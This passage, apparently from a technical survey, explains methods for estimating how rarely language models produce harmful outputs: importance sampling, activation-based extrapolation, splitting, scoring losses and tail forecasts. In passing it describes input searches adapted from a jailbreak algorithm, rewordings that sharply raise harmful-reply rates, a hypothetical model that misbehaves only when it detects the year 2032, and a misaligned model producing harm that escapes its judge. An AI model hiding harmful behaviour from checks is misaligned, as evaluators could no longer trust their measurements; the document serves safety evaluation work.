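For example, t might be a command that unlocks the hospital's medicine cabinet, which the model outputs on one in a million inputs and the rules predict on one in a billion. These errors lower average fidelity by only about 0.0001 percentage points, but G is 3 because the model outputs the command 1,000 times as often as the rules predict.

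A G of zero doesn't prove that the summary is right, since the model and the summary may produce the command on different inputs. If the rules never predict t, their rate is zero and G is infinite however rarely the model outputs t, so the engineer should report those cases separately. The comparison also depends on a good estimate of the model's rate, and existing estimators are often wrong by a factor of ten or more.

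### Two estimators that search for inputs

Two of Wu and Hilton's four methods use importance sampling, each with its own proposal distribution over inputs.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each position in the input separately. It computes the gradient of the target's logit, which approximates how much that logit would rise if a different token stood at a given position. Averaging over many inputs gives each token at each position a score s. The token's new probability is proportional to

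p · exp(s / T)

where p is its original probability and T, the temperature, sets how strongly the scores count. Suppose two tokens are equally likely at some position, with scores of 2 and 0, and T is 1. The first token now comes up 88% of the time. Its weight is 0.5 / 0.88, or about 0.57, and the weight of a whole input is the product of the weights at all its positions.

ITGIS cannot favour combinations of tokens. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same, making any one token more common at either position does little to produce matching pairs.

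Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) handles combinations by scoring the whole input at once. Its proposal distribution is proportional to p(x) · exp(logit / T), where "logit" is the target's logit after input x. Sampling from this distribution directly would require computing the logit for every possible input, so MHIS uses a random walk. At each step, it picks a random position and uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each input, in the long run, in proportion to its probability under the proposal distribution. Wu and Hilton adapted the suggestion step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for prompts that get past a model's safety training.

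Both methods return zero if none of the inputs they try produces the target.

### Two estimators that extrapolate from activations

The other two methods can give a positive estimate without ever seeing the target. Gaussian Logit Difference, the simplest, records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit on each random input, and fits a normal distribution to these gaps. If the target falls short by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, it would need a result five standard deviations above the mean to win. A normal distribution gives that a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. (Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula in practice.)

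Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with the model's activations, the list of numbers it computes for an input, just before it converts them into logits:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations. Rescale them so that all directions have equal variance and no two coordinates are correlated, which is known as whitening.
2. Find the shortest vector in these coordinates that would make the model output the target. Its direction is the one most relevant to the target.
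3. Split each recorded activation into a part a along this direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine the a from every input with the b from every input, and compute the share of these artificial activations that would produce the target.

With n = 65,536, there are 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial activations. To avoid checking them one by one, the program computes, for each b, the range of a values that would make the model output the target, then uses a sorted list to count the recorded values in that range.

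Suppose the target wins only when both a and b are unusually large, and each is large in one input in 10,000. The sample then contains six or seven inputs with a large a and about as many with a large b, but probably none with both. Pairing every a with every b gives about 43 successes in 4.3 billion pairs, or one in 100 million. This rate is correct if a and b are independent, meaning that a large a makes a large b neither more nor less likely. If the two are never large in the same input, the true rate is zero.

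Whitening ensures only that a and b are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. QLD also works best when a and b contribute about equally to the target. If the target required an a so extreme that it occurs once in 100 million inputs, but allowed any b, the sample would almost certainly contain no such a, and pairing the sampled values differently would not produce one.

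### Tests on three small models

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, each with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They used eight distributions of random text. One consists of hexadecimal characters, another of pieces of Python code ending in a colon, and a third of "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. A fourth consists of English words, and the other four are labelled camel, if, spanish and icl (for in-context learning). In all eight, each token is independent of the others, so the English text is a series of unrelated words.

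For each distribution, the researchers picked 256 target tokens at random from the chosen range. They found the true rates by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. QLD produces the same number of artificial activations, but it makes them by recombining only 65,536 real ones, so they contain much less information.

Both search methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD. QLD beat Gaussian Logit Difference, which was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. ARC suggests this is because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens, which ITGIS cannot represent.

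### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

Squared error is a poor score for these estimates because it hardly registers the rarest events. If the true rate is one in a billion, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true rate r to the estimate e:

loss = r/e − ln(r/e) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too low scores 10 − 2.3 − 1, or about 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 0.1 + 2.3 − 1, or about 1.4. (A footnote in ARC's post swaps the two rates, which would swap these two scores.) The asymmetry grows with the size of the error. An estimate a thousand times too high scores about 5.9, still less than one ten times too low.

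The Itakura–Saito loss is also a proper scoring rule, so an estimator minimises its expected loss by reporting the expected rate. Suppose the evidence makes the rate equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The best estimate under this loss is then the expected rate, about one in 200,000. Under squared error on a logarithmic scale, the best estimate would be one in 10 million, which is 50 times lower.

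An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the search methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every estimate e to a · eᶜ + b before scoring it, where a, b and c are constants. This turns every zero into the same small positive number. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that choosing the constants requires the true rates. Someone assessing a real model would not have those rates, so they would get the unadjusted zeros.

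Their replacement, the shifted-power Bregman loss, adds up the cost of every probability between the truth and the estimate:

loss = ∫ (u − r) · (u + ε)^(−α) du, from u = r to u = e

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how much worse underestimates are. Parulekar and Liu then multiply the loss by r^(α−2), so that the same relative error costs about the same at any rate. With ε close to zero, tenfold errors cost:

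| α | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.4 |

They recommend 1.5 for comparing methods and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks, where a missed danger matters far more than a false alarm.

The penalty for estimating zero is finite but somewhat arbitrary. With α = 1.5 and the paper's ε, it is about 30 if the true rate is one in a billion and about 3,400 if the true rate is one in 100,000. A larger ε would reduce both penalties, so the scores of methods that often return zero depend heavily on the choice of ε.

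### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu also propose a new estimator, based on adaptive multilevel splitting. It breaks a rare event into a series of fairly common steps, then multiplies the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before. The level here is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target has the highest logit once this margin reaches zero.

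Researchers had used splitting on the inputs of image classifiers, where a program can change a picture by tiny amounts. Text doesn't allow such small changes, so Parulekar and Liu apply the technique to activations:

1. Record activations for 65,536 random inputs, whiten them, and describe their distribution by a formula that allows more extreme values than a normal distribution does.
2. Start with 2,000 of the recorded activations and compute the margin for each.
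3. Set a threshold that about 40% of them exceed. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy through 900 small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the survival rates of all the rounds.

Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4 to the power of 23 is roughly 10⁻⁹. Each round only requires estimating a share of about 40%, and 2,000 activations are enough to do that accurately. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to partly written outputs, devoting more of the sampling to those that seem likely to lead to the rare event.

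The estimate applies to the fitted distribution, which may differ from the real one where it matters most. Across twelve targets with hexadecimal inputs, the estimate was at least 1,000 times too low for one target with the standard settings and for eleven with a normal distribution instead. Parulekar and Liu's standard formula also treats the coordinates as independent, so the method still partly relies on QLD's main assumption. Some of the extreme activations it reaches may not correspond to any text.

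### The best estimator depends on the penalty

Parulekar and Liu tested splitting against three of Wu and Hilton's methods on the same models and input distributions. The table shows average losses, where lower is better:

| Penalty and model | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (α = 1.5), 1 layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| Equal, 2 layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| Equal, 4 layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
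| Underestimates cost more (α = 2), 1 layer | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| Underestimates cost more, 2 layers | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Underestimates cost more, 4 layers | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, splitting performs best on two models and roughly ties on the third, where it did badly on hexadecimal inputs. When underestimates are penalized more heavily, QLD performs best on all three because its estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens, so it avoids most of the heavy penalties. Splitting's estimates are more accurate overall but sometimes far too low.

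The search methods, which performed best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, perform worst in Parulekar and Liu's. One reason is that their estimates of zero are now penalized in full. Another is that Parulekar and Liu found and fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its results. They don't report how much each change contributed.

Splitting's advantage with equal penalties is less certain than it looks in the table. A token with a rate of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the estimate used as its true rate has a relative standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the targets with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently on this score, though it kept its lead when they gave extra weight to the rarest remaining targets. Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token.

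For the hospital's engineer, the size of the individual errors matters more than the ranking. In repeated tests, the standard deviation of the error across tokens was between 0.6 and 1.8 powers of ten for QLD, and between 0.7 and 3.1 for splitting. A G of 1 could therefore come entirely from estimator error, and with hard inputs even a G of 3 could. Running the estimator again would not reveal this, because repeated runs on the same token usually agreed to within a small fraction of a power of ten, even when all of them were wrong.

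An engineer looking for dangerous commands that a summary misses might reasonably prefer QLD, because an overestimate leads only to an unnecessary investigation. But if QLD overestimates the probability of nearly every rare token, almost all summaries will seem to miss something. The engineer could first measure QLD's error on tokens common enough to count directly.

### Cheaper searches and larger models

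MHIS is slow because it has to run the whole model, forwards and backwards, for every suggested change to the input. *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* (Cao, Betancourt and colleagues) adds a quick gradient-based test that discards poor suggestions before the model runs. On the one-layer model, this reduced the running time by 16.4% with similar accuracy. That would allow about 20% more steps in the same time, which is little help when a search fails to find any examples.

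Their more informative results are on GPT-2, a larger model from 2019, where both the original and the faster version gave estimates far from the truth. Cao and colleagues suspect that the estimates were too low because, with a budget of 65,536 model runs, the walk rarely reached inputs that produce the target.

Importance sampling has worked on larger models when the inputs were simpler and the failures less rare. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* tests three models, including gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on school maths problems generated from templates. A small share of the problems caused most of the failures, so the paper uses the cross-entropy method to learn to draw those problems more often. The paper reports efficiency gains of up to 156 times. In Owen's example, however, the cross-entropy method settled on one of two kinds of failure and missed half the failure probability.

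This setting is far from the situations that worry ARC. A developer who feared a single token could block it with a filter, whereas a harmful plan may take thousands of tokens and involve actions in the outside world. ARC points out that the definition is broader than it seems. For instance, a second model could read the first model's code and output yes or no for whether it contains a bug. Real prompts are also not strings of independent tokens. QLD could work with realistic prompts without modification, but ITGIS could not. Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether their results hold for modern models.

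### Can estimation go further than adversarial training?

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that cause harmful outputs and train the model to respond differently. ARC argues that training a model to lower an estimate from ITGIS or MHIS would be effectively the same, because those estimates are based on inputs that the search has found. An estimate based on activations doesn't require finding such inputs. If developers could compute how that estimate changes with the model's weights, they could train the model to make a harmful output less likely without having seen the model produce it.

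ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. No practical search could find an input that produces one chosen code, but treating the output as random gives an easy estimate of the probability, 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a more worrying case, a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers might never produce the clues that indicate that year, and Hilton considers methods that look inside the model more promising for such failures than methods that only observe its outputs.

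The first experiments did not support this hope, since searching for inputs beat QLD. A reply in the discussion thread *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* calls the paper a negative but not conclusive result for ARC's agenda. Parulekar and Liu's comparison is more encouraging, because both activation methods beat both search methods on every model.

Even these results don't test the central claim, because every target in the benchmark had appeared among the 4.3 billion random inputs, so a large enough search could find it. If no search can find a failure, its estimated rate can't be checked against a true rate.

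Another reason to doubt that QLD would detect the 2032 model is that the mechanism that responds to that year may stay inactive if none of the 65,536 inputs suggests it. The recorded activations would then contain no trace of the mechanism, and QLD would extrapolate from the ordinary variation in the model's behaviour. Splitting would do the same because it starts from the same kind of recording. ARC hopes for better methods that model the activations layer by layer, which might detect an inactive mechanism because it is still present in the weights.

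Training against an estimate could also make it less accurate. In the earlier example, a and b were each large in one input in 10,000, and both the estimate and the true rate were one in 100 million. Suppose training makes large values of a ten times rarer, but b is now always large when a is. QLD's estimate falls to about one in a billion, while the true rate rises to one in 100,000. The training would not discourage this, because it rewards only a lower estimate.

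Latent adversarial training also lets developers train a model without finding harmful inputs. They alter the activations directly until the model produces a harmful output, then train it to resist the alteration. ARC describes this as roughly equivalent to assuming that the activations follow their observed distribution plus random noise. A better model of the activations might therefore improve on this method, but ARC has not yet shown that it does.

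Methods that work from the weights alone are at an early stage. Parulekar and Liu cite 2026 work by Wilson Wu and colleagues, who estimated the outputs of wide networks without running any samples and sometimes did better than sampling, including on rare events. But those networks were untrained, with random weights. For trained networks, ARC's *AlgZoo* offers test models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, and some of even these small models are still hard to explain.

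## Rare outputs for a fixed prompt, and forecasts for deployment

Wu and Hilton's models always chose the highest-scoring token, so only the input was random. Most chatbots also draw each token at random. At a temperature setting of 1, a token with a 2% probability comes up 2% of the time. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once.

Let h(x) be 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 otherwise. The risk of a prompt c is

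Q(c) = Pr[h(x) = 1], with x drawn from the model's replies to c

and the rate of harmful replies in use is the average risk over the prompts that people send:

R = Σ D(c) · Q(c)

where D(c) is the share of all prompts that are c. An R of one in a million can mean that one prompt in a million always gets a harmful reply. It can also mean that every prompt gets one once in a million replies. The difference matters when people ask again. Someone who sends 1,000 random prompts 1,000 times each has a 0.1% chance of a harmful reply in the first case and a 63% chance in the second.

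### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five safety-trained models. The questions come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and contain no tricks to get past safety training. The researchers first took each model's greedy reply, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step, and then drew 10,000 random replies per question. A separate judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and replies that scored at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

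| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy reply | Questions with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. Greedy replies showed no difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With a modest number of randomly sampled replies per question, Llama answered fewer questions harmfully than Qwen, but with 1,000 per question, Qwen answered fewer harmfully.

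The right-hand column counts a question once whether 1 or 5,000 of its replies were harmful, so it does not measure the rate of harm. By the 3/n rule, a question with no harmful reply in 10,000 could still have a risk of up to about 0.03%.

### Reweighting replies from a riskier model

Drawing 10,000 replies to each question means generating and judging over three million replies per model. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They draw replies from a second model, the proposal, which is similar to the original but more prone to the behaviour. They then weight each harmful reply as the hospital's engineers weighted their sampled states. For example, if 300 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and each of those 300 is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the original, the estimate is 0.3 × 0.001, or 0.0003.

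A reply's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so long replies can have extreme weights, as long episodes can. A defensive mixture of whole replies would limit these weights, but Angell and colleagues instead blend the two models' probabilities at every token. With equal shares, no token can have a weight above 2, but a reply of 100 tokens can have a weight of up to 2¹⁰⁰, which is too high a limit to be useful.

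A reasoning model can reach the same answer through many chains of reasoning. *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) points out that an answer can therefore be likely even when the chain that produced it is unlikely.

The estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and it saved the most replies where these were rarest.

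The comparison is weak evidence about smaller risks. It left out every question for which none of the 10,000 plain replies was harmful, and even when ten were harmful, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. For one question, the estimated risk for Phi-4 was five in a trillion, which is too small to check by plain sampling. The proposal may also have missed some kinds of harmful reply, as the hospital's detector missed people under blankets.

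### The same question in other words

Angell and colleagues also had the language model Grok-3 reword 309 of the questions 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated risk often changed by several powers of ten. For a question about spreading hostility to foreigners, Phi-4's risk was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

Choosing the worst of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, so the team checked them with fresh replies. For each of 100 questions, it drew 100 plain replies to the original wording and 100 to the worst rewrite. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewrites. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people ask the same question in their own words.

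### Rates down to one in a billion

Angell and colleagues need examples of the harmful behaviour to build and tune their proposal, and these are hard to collect when the behaviour is very rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, learn a proposal without such examples. Their proposal is an altered copy of the original model, and a penalty during training keeps its token probabilities close to the original's.

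They split the relative variance of an importance-sampling estimate from N replies into two parts:

relative variance = (1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's replies in which the event occurs, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the proposal distorts the mix of ways the event can happen. It is zero if the proposal makes all of them more common by the same factor.

The hospital's two detectors show why both parts of the bracket matter. With the detector that recognised everyone on the floor, a quarter of the draws produced an event and all events had equal weight, so the bracket is 3 + 0. With the detector that overlooked people under blankets, it is about 5 + 20,000, and a sample of 1,000 draws would rarely reveal the 20,000. Iterative Unalignment sets the strength of its training penalty from the effective sample size, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that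 the observed weights cannot prove that the proposal covers ways an event could occur that have not yet been sampled.

The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. In most of the events, a chosen token appears at least once in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. For events of this kind, the researchers could avoid counting occurrences, which would take far too many replies at the lowest rates. At each step of an ordinary reply, they recorded the probability of the chosen token, whether or not the model drew it, and stopped once it had appeared. The sum of these probabilities, averaged over replies, equals the true rate. About a million replies gave the rarest rates to within roughly 1%.

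An estimator passed the main test if 95% of its repeated estimates were within a factor of ten of the truth. For GPT-2 and tokens with rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, plain sampling needed about 87 million ten-token replies to pass, while Iterative Unalignment needed 349. For 50-token replies, they needed 92 million and 1,103 respectively. Most of Iterative Unalignment's computation goes into training the proposal. With training included, it was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling on average, at all three reply lengths and every accuracy level shown.

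The efficiency gains were much smaller for more complicated events. When three given words had to appear in any order, the method was 11 times as efficient as plain sampling for the rarest combination. For the most common combination, plain sampling was about 150 times as efficient, because training took far more computation than generating the few hundred replies that plain sampling needed.

None of the events was a harmful plan or a dangerous sequence of actions. The method also needs a smooth signal that rises as the model gets closer to producing the event. The signal for a single word can be its probability, but a harmful plan has no equally obvious signal. In a preliminary test, the error grew when the signal did not exactly match the event.

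### A random walk through replies

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from statistical physics that leaves the model unchanged. Like MHIS, it is a random walk, but through replies instead of inputs. At each step, the program cuts the current reply at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favors, by a known amount, replies that are more extreme on some measure, such as how hard they are to read. Correcting for this bias gives the rate at which the model ordinarily produces such replies.

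The team tested this on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. They compared the walk with 4.2 million stories drawn by plain sampling, which took about the same number of generated tokens. The walk estimated rates of very hard-to-read stories that were orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could measure. It also showed that many of these stories repeat one syllable dozens of times, and that the model gives such text a surprisingly high probability. In the most extreme range, some estimates still changed substantially when the walk ran twice as long, so they are probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

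The walk needs only replies from the model, so outside researchers could use it without access to the weights. It can get stuck, however, if no gradual path leads to the event. Yang and colleagues ran it on five of their single-token events, with 1.38 times the computing budget of their own method:

| True rate | Iterative Unalignment | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 in 10,000 | 6.2 in 10,000 | 6.0 in 10,000 |
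| 1.1 in 100,000 | 0.75 in 100,000 | 0.74 in 100,000 |
| 1.8 in a million | 2.4 in a million | 0 |
| 1.2 in 10 million | 0.94 in 10 million | 0 |
| 1.4 in 100 million | 1.3 in 100 million | 0 |

The walk can fail in this way even when it passes the usual convergence checks. The developers of the competing method made the comparison and used one fixed set of bonuses for all events, so Dorman and colleagues' method might do better with tuning.

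### What a small rate means at large volume

If each query has an independent probability p of a harmful reply, n queries produce n · p harmful replies on average. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a rate of one in a million, this gives:

| Queries | Expected harmful replies | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
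| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

The expected number and the chance are nearly equal when both are small, but not at a million queries. Some batches of a million contain two or three harmful replies, and 37% contain none. (A footnote by Angell and colleagues uses the approximation at exactly this point, where it would give a chance of 100%.)

The formula also assumes that the queries are independent. Suppose the million queries consist of 10,000 different prompts, each sent 100 times, and the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. If one prompt in a million triggers harm, the expected number of harmful replies is still 1. But the chance of any harm is only 1%, and if harm occurs, it will usually occur 100 times.

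### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

A test with 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million failure, but it may show how close the model comes to one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the risk Q(c) of every test query, even if no reply was harmful, and uses the highest risks to forecast what will happen with many more queries.

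They convert each risk p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the far end of many distributions has a simple form. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

with a negative slope a. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

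The line means that the exponent of the risk shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries start at a risk of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1% at 10⁻⁴, so that the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Extending the line gives exponents of about 2.67 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000, which are risks of about one in 470 and one in 60.

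The main experiments used 100,000 generated requests for each of 19 dangerous substances. Repeated sampling would have been too expensive, so the risk was usually the probability of one specific harmful text. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They forecast the results for between 10,000 and 90,000 queries from 100 to 1,000, and for some measures went up to 500,000. As a baseline, they fitted a normal curve to the scores of all the test queries, so that ordinary queries determined the tail. The table shows average errors in powers of ten:

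| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set risk (from 1,000 queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast for the riskiest query was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. It was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. If the average error of 1.7 powers of ten covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must be off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

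A test that targets one specific text misses every other wording of the same information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 replies per query and searching them for keywords. The average error for the riskiest query fell to 0.17 powers of ten. That test left out substances for which some early query already had a risk of 0.5 or more, because a developer would not need a forecast for those.

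Angell and colleagues combined their own risk estimates with a simpler forecast. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The formula predicted the results well when they used 30% of their 7,725 rewritten questions to forecast the other 70%. But when no test query exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the predicted chance is zero for any n. The fitted line is needed to forecast risks higher than those already seen, because this formula cannot.

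### A tail the test never reached

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined the sources of error in the fitted line. Chance alone tends to make the forecast slightly too high. The method assumes that about one query in 1,000 exceeds the highest of 1,000 sampled scores, but the geometric mean across samples is only about one in 1,800. The line therefore predicts that high scores will appear after fewer queries than they actually do. This may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low in only 34% of cases, when an unbiased method would be too low in about half.

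The forecast can be too high or too low, depending on the shape of the tail. It is too low if the scores rise faster than a straight line. The most dangerous case is a rare kind of input that is missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example with a simulated agent that must reach a goal on a grid. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps, and the rest contain none. A test of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including no layouts with traps, while a deployment of 1,920 layouts includes about three on average. A line fitted only to layouts without traps describes how badly the agent does on those layouts, not on the ones with traps.

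The forecasts also failed on prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took conversations marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had mostly generated their requests from a fixed instruction for each substance, so their sets were probably more uniform than sets of real conversations.

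Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the grid task, this reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for higher return on the same layouts reduced it by a factor of 15. Both kinds of training used large sets of layouts that included the traps, so the approach does not help with a hazard that nobody has sampled.

Unlike importance sampling, extrapolation does not require producing the failure. This is an advantage because deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test.

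### Errors of the judge and changes in the prompts

When harmful replies are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce a large share of the flagged replies. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. Even if a model never gave a harmful reply, 63% of questions would then have at least one flagged reply in 10,000 samples. Only 17.9% of questions for Olmo-3-7B had a flagged reply, so if false alarms are equally likely for every reply and every model, they can explain at most 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. But models phrase their refusals differently, and a judge may misread some more often than others. Drawing more samples does not fix these errors, but people can catch them by reading the flagged replies.

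Harmful replies that the judge misses are harder to find, because nobody reads the millions of replies it passed. If the judge misses half the harmful replies at random, the estimate is half the true rate, and if it misses one kind entirely, the estimate leaves that kind out. Angell and colleagues add that a capable misaligned model might produce harmful replies that escape detection.

The prompts can also change after the test. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 10 million, and then one prompt in 100,000 is of a new kind that always triggers harm. The mix of prompts has changed by only 0.001%, but the rate of harmful replies is now about 100 times higher. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard measures and still have an arbitrarily large gap between their highest risks. Jones and colleagues did not test such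 shifts, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

One way to reduce the problem is to test on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) takes conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is used to forecast the rate after release. The prompts are realistic, but each conversation yields only a reply or two, so very rare events are as hard to measure as with any plain sample.

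Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead generate artificial prompts from a precisely defined distribution and use a form of splitting to estimate how often a model's reply runs on far too long or repeats itself. The method takes as few as 200 evaluations and works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4. But the estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

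### Summaries that name only the most likely action

A summary of a stochastic policy often names only the most likely action in each state. Suppose the hospital retrains its robot so that, when a person is on the floor ahead, it stops with probability 0.999 at each step and drives on with probability 0.001. "Stop" is then the most likely action in every hazard state, and a tree that predicts "stop" in those states can have an average fidelity of 100%. Even a worst-case search would find no disagreement if it compared the tree only with the most likely actions.

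The robot still hits people in about 1% of encounters, assuming it makes ten decisions in each and one wrong decision is enough to cause a collision. A hospital with 100 such encounters a year has a 63% chance of at least one collision. Judging Llama-3.1-8B by its greedy replies similarly understates the risk, because those replies are harmless for 98.4% of the questions, although most of those questions have a measurable risk of a harmful reply.

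Comparing full distributions helps only if the score is sensitive to small probabilities. If the policy gives "forward" a probability of 0.001 and the tree gives it 0.000001, the total variation distance is about 0.001 and the KL divergence about 0.006. Both scores look excellent, although the tree understates the probability of the dangerous action by a factor of 1,000. The gap is 3 on the base-10 logarithmic scale used for comparing rare tokens.

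Recording only the robot's actions would not reveal the problem either. In 50 recorded states with a person on the floor, there is a 95% chance that the robot never drives on. But its network computes the probability of "forward" in each of these states, and the engineers can log that number instead of waiting for the robot to act on it, just as Yang and colleagues added up the probabilities of words that never appeared. They can then fit the summary to the logged probabilities and compare

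Σ d(s) · π(dangerous action | s)

for the policy and the summary, where π(… | s) is the probability of that action in state s. This comparison is cheap when a single action is dangerous by itself. If the harm depends on a long series of actions, such as the hundreds of tokens in a reply, no single probability reveals it, and engineers have to estimate the rate by sampling whole episodes.
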